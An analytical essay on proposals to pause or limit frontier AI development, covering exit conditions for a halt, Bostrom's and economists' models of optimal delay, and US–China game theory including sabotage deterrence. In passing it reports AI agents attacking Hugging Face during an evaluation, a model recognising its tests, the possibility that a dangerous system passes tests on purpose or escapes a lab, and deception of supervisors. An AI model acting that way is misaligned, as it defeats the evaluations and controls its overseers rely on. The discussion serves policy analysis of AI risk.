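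Amodei rejects a general stop partly because of his concerns about authoritarian rivals and lost benefits, and partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He objects to treating AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the danger depends heavily on how carefully developers train, inspect and release their models. If he is right, slowing down enough to take care could remove most of the risk, and a full stop would add little.

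The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without explaining why Anthropic could build superintelligence safely, or how it would notice if it couldn't. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. This is a good question, because negotiators could meet Amodei's objection only if he answered yes.

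Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that they would bind a company determined to evade them. He expects such a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He adds that the evaluators already working inside laboratories lack the full access that employees have, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Casar and Sanders object to pacing more generally. Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. The comparison fits if nobody can make superintelligence safe, but if safety research can catch up, slowing down might give it enough time.

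### A ceiling relative to people

Altman and Brockman's first principle would restrict even an AI system that did exactly what its developers intended, so solving the alignment problem would not be enough to remove the limit. They think such a system could still escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand. For example, if it designed an economic policy that worked but no economist could follow the reasoning, officials could accept or reject the policy but not judge it.

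Altman says that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal would let the limit rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman calls it a high-level idea whose details will matter a great deal. The essay for OpenAI doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, which are the most important details.

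The proposal for the nearer future is more definite. It builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that he called for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they must make before each threshold. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. If that continues and the rule is strict, development would have to stop there until somebody found a better way to monitor models. Companies could probably pass a lenient rule with little change.

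### What would end a halt

"Broad scientific consensus", the condition in the 2025 statement, leaves open which scientists count, how many have to agree and what they have to agree on. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% gave a lower chance. If consensus meant that nine in ten researchers put the risk below 10%, that share would have to rise by 28 percentage points. But few people would call a 9% risk of extinction safe, and a stricter standard would be harder to meet. Anyone surveying scientists to test for consensus would also have to decide whether to include employees of AI companies, who know the systems best but could become rich if the survey found that consensus existed.

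Finke considers three possible meanings of "proven safe". In the most literal, researchers would extract a readable algorithm from a neural network and check a mathematical proof that the algorithm meets a safety requirement. Many developers consider this intractable, and someone would still have to define "does no serious harm" mathematically. In another, researchers would identify every concept that a network uses and show that these concepts explain its output.

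A more practical version would pay testers to attack the system. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the organisers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A halt lifted after the first test would have ended too early. Such tests also mainly concern misuse, and give little evidence about whether a system would resist its own developers.

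Carlsmith opposes requiring anything close to proof of safety before a halt ends. While a halt lasts, people still face diseases, wars and pandemics that safe superintelligence might help to prevent, so he would weigh the benefits of another year of delay against its harms. Some advocates of a halt would keep it even for a 1% risk of catastrophe, however quickly safety research is progressing. On Carlsmith's view, they would have to show that another year would reduce that risk enough to justify the wait.

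Finke treats the exit as a problem of treaty design. Meeting a condition can end an agreement or only relax it, for example by raising the limit on training compute. If the agreement is relaxed in small steps, a mistake at one step need not lead straight to superintelligence. Finke judges conditions by whether they track the danger, whether countries can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. No condition rates high on both tracking the danger and ease of verification. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, while progress in safety tracks the danger best but is harder to verify.

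If an agreement were set to end after a period without serious AI accidents, that period would provide little evidence about stronger models, because any accidents would involve the models the agreement still allowed. People who wanted the agreement to continue could also cause an accident on purpose. Companies would have the opposite incentive, to meet the wording of the condition whether or not the danger had fallen.

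Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with a list of achievements that would end the whole treaty. Most of their exit clauses cover a country leaving early. Finke therefore recommends restricting AI at once and using the next five years to decide on the conditions for ending the treaty. A new organisation would propose the conditions, and the member countries would have to accept them. If the countries could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

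A country that wants to resume AI development could therefore reject every condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. The MIRI researchers want the halt in their agreement to continue until there is consensus on alignment, strong controls against misuse and a global AI project under international monitoring. If the project needed a particular country's participation, that country could prolong the halt by staying out. Making Finke's two-year extension automatic would be safer if a premature restart could cause irreversible harm, though fewer countries might then sign.

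The Sanders–Casar halt would be easier to end, since the new agency could open and publish its rules even if no one had solved alignment. The president could shorten the halt by rushing through weak rules, or prolong it for years by leaving the agency unfinished.

### More ability without new training

Suppose a company stops all training and keeps one finished model. Its engineers then write software that lets a thousand copies divide up a project, check each other's work and store what they learn in shared files. The model's parameters don't change, but the copies together can finish projects that a single copy could not.

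The 2023 letter would have allowed this because it covered only training. The compute limits in the MIRI researchers' agreement would also allow it, though the agreement's ban on research towards superintelligence might not. An official would have to decide whether the engineers were doing forbidden research or writing an ordinary business program. The company would cross Aguirre's line if the software gave a general and highly capable model enough autonomy. It could easily do this by accident, because a few pages of code can provide that autonomy.

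The Sanders–Casar ban would apply if the copies together reached superintelligence. It also includes systems that developers could easily modify to reach that level, so it might cover the model even before anyone had written the software. A company could then be running a banned system without knowing it until someone else made the discovery. According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but it could not recall an open-weight model from everyone who had downloaded it.

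Amodei's waiting period would probably not help. If the engineers had their idea on day 100, the model would already be allowed to work on its successors, and no new wait would begin unless the law treated the software as a new model. His risk assessments cover internal use, so they could detect the change if the company had to repeat them. Altman and Brockman's thresholds could miss it if they were based mainly on perplexity, because the model would predict text exactly as before. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

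A limit on training compute is relatively easy to check, but it would miss progress that comes from improving the software around a model or having more copies work together. A limit on what systems can do would cover that progress, but someone would have to test the systems. A law could combine the two by capping training compute and requiring companies to retest a model whenever they substantially change the software around it or the number of copies that work together. The retests would not cover systems built by people who download an open-weight model and write the software themselves.

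## How much delay would be worth

A government that could stop and restart all dangerous AI development at will would still have to decide when to restart it. Researchers could use each extra year to make superintelligence safer, but people would die that year whom superintelligence might have saved.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery. The operation could kill the patient, but the disease will kill them without it, and a better surgeon may be available later. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Russell and others have used, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe. About 170,000 people already die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. His comparison also has a weakness, because a patient can consent to surgery,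 but launching superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people who haven't all agreed to it.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 if the launch succeeds, because everyone would then have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch with catastrophe risk x therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or if x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

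This test compares launching now with never launching, but a launch can also be delayed. A launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone would pass the test, and it would still be a terrible idea if waiting five years could cut the risk to 5%.

### When another year pays

Let p be the probability that a launch kills everyone, and m the probability that a person dies of something else within a year. If developers launch today, each person has a chance of 1 − p of reaching a world with safe superintelligence. If they wait a year and the risk falls to p′, a person also has to survive the year. Waiting is better if

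(1 − m)(1 − p′) > 1 − p.

When m is small, this is nearly the same as

p − p′ > m(1 − p).

Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk, p, by more than m × (1 − p), where m is the share of people who die each year. Carlsmith puts m at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. If p is 20%, the risk has to fall by 0.6 percentage points over the year. If p is 99%, it has to fall by only 0.0075 points, because someone who dies during the delay loses only a 1% chance of a good outcome.

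*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) applies much the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Binder also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than that, so spreading safety techniques might backfire, presumably because it could persuade such people to launch an AGI.

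An invented case shows how the rule works over several years. The risk starts at 20% and halves every five years. In the first year it falls by 2.6 percentage points, far more than the 0.6 needed. But each halving removes fewer points than the one before, and in the eleventh year the risk falls by about 0.65 points when more than 0.7 is needed. The table shows how long waiting is worthwhile in this case for three values of m. The last is Carlsmith's rough figure for existential risks other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

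| Background risk per year (m) | Years for which waiting pays | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | About 2 | 15% |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's death rate) | About 10 | 5% |
| 0.1% (other existential risks) | About 24 | 0.7% |

The risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile does not depend on the starting risk. If the risk began at 99% and halved just as fast, waiting would be worthwhile for about 21 years with m at 0.75%, until the risk fell to the same 5%.

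This illustration leaves out the value of the years people live while they wait and how good life would be after a successful launch. It assumes that a successful launch ends every other danger, that m stays constant, that someone can choose the launch date, and that enforcing the wait harms nobody. It also treats extinction as the worst possible result, although a misaligned superintelligence might keep people alive in misery.

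### Bostrom's fuller models

Bostrom fills some of these gaps. In his timing model, people value the years they live before the launch, and a success reduces the death rate to m₁ without eliminating it. If the catastrophe risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at rate r, the best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m + r) / (m − m₁)],

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Bostrom sets m at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%. For a risk that halves every five years, r is about 0.139, and the formula gives a wait of 2.2 years from a starting risk of 20%. With Carlsmith's 0.75% it gives 10.5 years. The death rate therefore explains nearly all of the difference between Bostrom's answer and the ten years in the table.

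Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% annual risk of death is too high, and for the next few years he is clearly right. Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years of remaining life he assumes. This treats people as equally likely to die in each of those years, but most people alive today will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year, the same as Carlsmith's rate. That rate would become too low during a long delay, because the people alive today would be getting older. The best wait in this example is probably still much closer to ten years than to two.

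The waits below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which use the 2.5% death rate. The first column gives the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
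| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Worthwhile delays are short when safety research goes very well, because researchers soon finish most of the work. They are also short when it goes badly, because waiting achieves little, unless the starting risk is extreme. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and research makes slow but useful progress.

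The answer can also change completely depending on how people value their later years. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table recommends launching at once. If people discount each later year of life by 3%, the best wait becomes 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. If they are as reluctant to gamble with years of life as people in health studies seem to be, the best wait is 4.4 years. Experiments can't settle which of these preferences is right, so a government starting from this level of risk could get almost any answer it wanted.

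In a later version of the model, the pace of safety research changes over time. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because they can test it and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 10.5% within 16 months but then take another five years to reach 8%. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, or 6.3 years if the risk starts at 80% or more.

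Amodei similarly says that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. Bostrom goes further and sometimes recommends speeding up first, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, if the system would otherwise arrive in five years and the risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years early.

This is close to the opposite of a ban on training, and it depends heavily on the model's assumption that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, which lets researchers study a finished system for months without risk. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any launch. If a superintelligent system could escape the laboratory in the same way, the months after its completion would be the most dangerous time to have it, and hurrying to finish it would be a mistake.

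Bostrom also considers a version with tests, in which nobody knows the starting risk and a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Developers launch sooner after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. Testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. People do better on average with the tests in all eight scenarios. But Bostrom assumes that the results reflect the real risk, and a dangerous system that recognised a test could pass it on purpose. GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its tests.

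### Whose lives count

People have different interests in an early launch. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, while a very frail person might have a 10% chance. If the launch risk is 20%, the 20-year-old gains from waiting a year if that risk falls by more than about 0.06 percentage points, but the frail person gains only if it falls by more than 8 points. Bostrom concludes that a government that gives priority to the worst off should generally launch earlier, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He admits that this reverses if people think a life is complete at about 70, because the young would then have the most to lose.

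Carlsmith's main objection is that this calculation ignores everyone who has not been born yet, which he considers a glaring moral omission. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, whereas civilisation can still reach a good future if a launch comes ten years late, although many people alive today will not see it. On this view, the main risk of waiting is that something other than AI destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts that risk at 0.1% a year, which is where the 24 years in the first table come from.

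He estimates that waiting is worth it as long as the risk from misaligned AI falls by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on whose interests count. He expects researchers to manage this for years but perhaps not for decades, so he does not recommend waiting 24 years. The background risk could also change. If weaker AI systems made engineered pandemics more likely and raised the background risk to 1% a year, waiting would be worth it for only about eight years in the 20% example. Better medicine or defences would make a longer wait worthwhile, and existing AI tools could help provide them.

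Counting future generations also affects how much delay is worth when the risk is small. Suppose a launch has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe and other existential risks total 0.1% a year. Even if waiting eventually removed the whole 1%, a delay of more than about ten years would add more risk than it removed. Carlsmith's objection to demanding near-proof of safety therefore holds however much weight we give to people not yet born.

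Carlsmith also doubts that Bostrom describes what living people want. If Bostrom did, people should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives. Hardly anyone is, and it isn't obvious that this is a mistake. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

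In an opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he has set aside the goal of minimising existential risk, which anyone judging the best date all things considered would have to include. He also says that his models do not by themselves support any policy, partly because a badly run pause could make things worse.

### Two models from economics

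Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighs the danger of AI against economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest case, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. Society chooses how many years to run AI before switching it off for good. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value the extra consumption more than the lives put at risk.

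Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly extinction risk, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Society should stop when

v = g/δ,

which is 10 with these numbers. Jones starts with v at about 6. As people grow richer, v rises, because another car or holiday adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying.

How long society should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly v rises. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should run it for 40 years, making people about 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If the benefits of consumption level off faster, at a rate economists also consider reasonable, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%. As Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work, people should tolerate far more risk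 if AI also reduces mortality. In that case they are risking years of life to gain more years of life, which lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

In this simple case, the 1% risk never falls, so a temporary pause has no purpose. Jones's model is more useful for testing the claim that economic growth alone could justify a large risk of extinction. That claim holds only if very rich people still care a great deal about becoming richer.

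*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, is about how fast to adopt a technology that might be harmful. Companies can adopt it in some sectors before others, but they may be unable to stop using it once they depend on it. People do not know whether a disaster is possible, and each year without one makes them more confident that it isn't. The best plan is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as confidence grows, starting in sectors where a failure would do less damage.

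Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would have a 30% chance of causing a visible disaster in any given year. After five years without such a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 4%. A government might allow it in customer service from the start, but in power stations only after those five years.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. When the possible damage is large and grows with productivity, people gain more by learning about the harm before they depend on the technology. Companies that do not pay for all the damage they cause will adopt it too quickly, so Acemoglu and Lensman see a role for regulation that differs between sectors.

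Their model supports gradual use of AI more than it supports stopping training. It applies well to fraud, medical errors or unreliable agents, since people can survive these harms and learn from them, but poorly to superintelligence, because the first disaster might leave no survivors to learn from it.

### The numbers nobody has

The present death rate is well known because governments count deaths. Nobody can measure the chance that a launch would end in catastrophe, the yearly risk from all other threats to civilisation, or how long people would live if everything went well. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for that lifespan is an assumption about medicine that does not yet exist.

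The best delay depends heavily on how fast the catastrophe risk would fall during a pause, which is the hardest number to find. In the example with a starting risk of 20% and a death rate of 0.75%, the best delay is about four years if the risk halves every year, and about ten years if it halves every five years or every ten. If halving takes 20 years, the best delay is a little over three years, and if it takes 30, it is best to launch at once.

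Officials also couldn't learn the rate at which delay reduces risk as they went along. To decide whether another year of delay was worthwhile, they might have to distinguish a 20% risk of catastrophe from a 19.4% risk. Reliably detecting that difference by counting catastrophes would take about 70,000 launches of the same system at each date, and in reality there would be only one. Researchers can measure related things, such as how often a model deceives its supervisors in experiments, but they don't know how to convert these results into a probability of catastrophe.

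The speed of safety research would also depend on whether the pause let researchers work with strong models, and on how well they used the time. Choosing a ten-year pause over a two-year one is therefore mostly a judgement about safety research, even when the choice is calculated with a formula.

### Being able to stop

If nobody knows the right delay, it makes sense to prepare to stop before deciding whether to do it. Carlsmith calls this building the brakes and thinks the case for it is quite strong. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar proposal to a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca). He explained that an "off-switch" would mean having the technical, institutional and legal capacity to stop, not shutting down all AI development, and said the world does not yet have that capacity.

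An example with invented numbers shows what such a brake could be worth. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a launch carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it carries a 50% risk. Seven years of safety research would cut either risk to a fifth, but about 5% of people would die of other causes in the meantime. If developers launch at once, a person has a 94.1% chance of living to see a launch that avoids catastrophe. If developers wait seven years in both situations, the chance is 93.8%. If they can find out which situation they are in and wait only in the dangerous one, it is 97.6%.

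The ability to stop is therefore valuable even to someone who thinks AI is probably safe and would vote against a pause today. In this example it adds 3.5 percentage points to each person's chance, so it would be worth building if building it reduced that chance by less than 3.5 points. Governments have to build it before the evidence arrives, because they would need time to draft the laws, train inspectors and find out where the chips are.

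The 97.6% figure also holds only if the evidence is clear and comes in time, and people act on it. If tests missed the danger half the time, the brake would add only about 1.8 percentage points. It would add nothing if the tests always missed the danger, or if the people in charge saw it and launched anyway.

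## Whether rivals would stop together

A government that thinks the next AI systems are too dangerous can order its own companies to stop, but not those of a rival country. Whether both countries would stop depends on what each could gain by racing and what it expects the other to do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. Whatever his partner does, each suspect serves less time if he confesses. Both therefore confess and serve five years, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

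In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects help should go after the stag, and one who expects his partner to wander off should settle for a hare. Game theorists call an outcome stable, or an equilibrium, if neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The stag hunt has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares, while the prisoner's dilemma has only one.

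If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to stop needs penalties to enforce it, because each country gains by breaking the promise even if it trusts the other completely. In a stag hunt, each country wants to keep its promise as long as it believes the other will. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can then be self-fulfilling, since a country that assumes its rival will race starts racing and gives the rival a reason to race.

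### How much trust it takes

Carlsmith gives an example with two countries in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if only your country races to superintelligence, 60% if only the rival races, and 10% if neither does.

Suppose also that the risk of extinction is 55% if both countries race, and that each is equally likely to win. Extinction is worth 0 to your country, a world it leads is worth 1, and a world the rival leads is worth v, a number between 0 and 1. If neither races, they share influence, which is worth the midpoint, (1 + v)/2. The rival makes the same assumptions with the roles reversed, so it thinks its own AI is safer.

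| What happens | Value to your country | Value if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 | 0.68 |
| Only your country races | 0.5 × 1 | 0.50 |
| Only the rival races | 0.4 × v | 0.20 |
| Both race | 0.45 × (1 + v)/2 | 0.34 |

If the rival holds back, your country does better by holding back too when 0.45(1 + v) is more than 0.5, which means v is above about 0.11. If the rival races, your country does better by racing too, because 0.225(1 + v) is more than 0.4v for every v up to 1. So for any v between about 0.11 and 1, it is stable for both countries to race and also for both to hold back, which makes the game a stag hunt. Below about 0.11 it is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country thinks a world led by its rival would be almost as bad as extinction.

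In the stag hunt, whether your country should hold back depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to do the same. With v at 0.5, it should hold back if it thinks that chance is at least 44%. The threshold rises to 83% if v is 0.2 and falls to 22% if v is 0.8. Two governments could therefore agree about every risk and still act differently because one is more afraid of living under its rival.

The result also depends on how much safer the world becomes if both hold back. If the risk fell to only 40%, rather than 10%, v would have to be above 0.67 for restraint to be stable. If the rival agreed that its own AI was more dangerous, trust would matter less. Once v passed about 0.82, the rival would rather let your country race alone than join in, and the only stable outcome would be for both to hold back.

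AI companies have a similar problem. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She also expects that pausing later would set a company back further. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but it might fall several months behind if its competitors' AI did all of their research. The same would be true of countries, which is a reason to negotiate early.

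### When pausing serves both countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a country should pause out of self-interest. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs each country C, which can be more than 1.

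A country should pause when its rival pauses if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

and should pause even when its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

Here s is the chance, 0.85, that a country that races and wins avoids catastrophe, and L is the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. B is the speed advantage from racing and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about the technology. When σ is higher, luck matters more relative to speed. If only one of two equally capable countries races, it wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% when σ is 0.2.

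The formulas give these ranges of C for two equally capable countries.

| Case | Both race | Trust decides | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

In the winner-takes-all case, both countries race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. This threshold, C = 1.6, corresponds to a v of about 0.61 in Carlsmith's example, where restraint already became stable at 0.11. The thresholds differ mainly because racing is much less dangerous here, with a risk of 15% instead of 50% or more.

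Roussel and colleagues may overstate the benefits of pausing, because they assume that a pause removes all danger and that one of the countries still wins. These assumptions fit a slow and careful race better than a halt that could last for decades.

They also argue that a moratorium may be closer to countries' self-interest than people commonly assume, because concern about losing control of AI has grown. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 letter, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November, and the 2024 agreement by eleven countries and the European Union to form a network of AI safety institutes. Some of their evidence is out of date. For example, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

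They also show only that people fear AI more. C is the harm from losing control relative to the prize for winning, so it stays the same if governments fear AI twice as much but want it twice as much. Trump called AI the biggest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution in his November speech in Shenzhen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The claim that a moratorium is getting closer seems plausible for scientists and voters, but there is little evidence for it among the governments that would have to agree to one. The paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter.

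### Deniers, latecomers and new governments

A rival that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to hold back. If it puts the extinction risk at 2% whatever anyone does, and v is 0.5, it would value racing alone at 0.98. It would value the outcomes where both countries race or both hold back at about 0.74 each. It would therefore race if the other country stopped, and would gain nothing from an agreement. Carlsmith considers this worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides want the agreement. With the rival racing, the other country would do better by racing too, even if it took the danger seriously.

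Trust is harder when more countries are involved. In the example with v at 0.5, your country needed a 44% chance that its rival would hold back. If eight rivals each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 43%. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-country model by arguing that few countries have the necessary chips and talent, but they expect additional players to make pausing less attractive.

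Unequal capabilities can also prevent a joint pause. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and one country would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. Under the formulas, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C is above about 1. The country behind races if C is below 3.7, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. At a C of 2, these two countries therefore could not agree to pause, although equally capable rivals could if they trusted each other.

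*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Even a sincere promise may not last, because new leaders may want different things and the leaders who made it may change their minds once AI gives them far more power. A country that broke such a promise might also gain so much that a damaged reputation would hardly matter.

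A promise to pause has the same problems. Leaders can make it somewhat more believable by announcing it publicly, because they would then lose support if they broke it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters might be less forgiving if breaking it also put them in danger.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

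Countries that don't trust each other could try to restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and go as far as bombing the data centres. Because each country knows this, none makes the attempt.

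Such a threat can remove the incentive to race. In the worked example with v at 0, racing alone is worth 0.05 more than joint restraint. Suppose there is a 50% chance that sabotage would stop the racer, force both countries back to restraint and, by ruining equipment, leave the racer 0.05 worse off than under joint restraint. The racer's expected gain over joint restraint would then be zero.

This kind of deterrence is less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack if some of its weapons survive, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. To do that, it needs to know how close its rival is, and even developers can't predict what their next model will do. A country that waits too long may lose its chance, so it is tempted to attack early, perhaps on weak evidence. The threat of attack gives its rival a reason to hide or scatter its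 data centres, which weakens the evidence further.

Governments may also mistake accidents for attacks, as many Americans seem to have done during the outages of November 2026. If a large training cluster failed during a crisis with China, the president might have to decide within hours whether it was sabotage.

Patell and Guest warn that some governments might risk nuclear war to stop what they see as a threat to their survival, even if the threat is imaginary. Governments might also attribute a private company's success to the company's home government, as Chinese military researchers did with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program.

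Hendrycks and his co-authors think preventive attacks are far more likely than some other researchers do. Patell and Guest would reassure other governments to make such attacks less likely. Governments that attack out of fear have to believe that AI could give the United States overwhelming power, that the United States is about to get that power, and that it would use it to destroy them. If a government puts the probabilities of these at 50%, 50% and 20%, the combined chance is 5%. Reassurances that cut the last figure to 10% would halve the combined chance, which might be enough to prevent an attack. Sabotage seems most useful as a last resort, since a country that relies on it has to keep preparing for war.

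### What Washington and Beijing say

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they haven't agreed to slow its development. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let the two sides share methods for testing advanced models before release. They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The channel could help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't restrict either country's AI development.

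Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would restrict how armies use AI without limiting how capable it becomes. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

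In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI. He admitted, according to Interfax-Ukraine, that it has some bad elements that people need to manage carefully. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he has elsewhere called warnings about AI a "hoax". China's leaders may see him as a rival who denies the danger.

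Xi called on China and the United States to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. His position is friendlier to an agreement than Trump's, but he did not propose a pause. Roussel and colleagues also mention that the Chinese company Alibaba plans to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment behind the plan.

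In their model, the leading country is the first to accept a pause and the country behind is the last. In public, the opposite has happened, with Xi more open to coordination than Trump. Trump may see little danger in losing control, or may value the American lead too much to risk it. Xi has more to gain from talking about coordination, because China would benefit if such talk slowed the United States. His words are therefore weak evidence that China would stop. An offer to let inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence.

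The two countries are also still competing over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced AI chips, and China objected. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it can still buy from Nvidia because it is trying to make its own.

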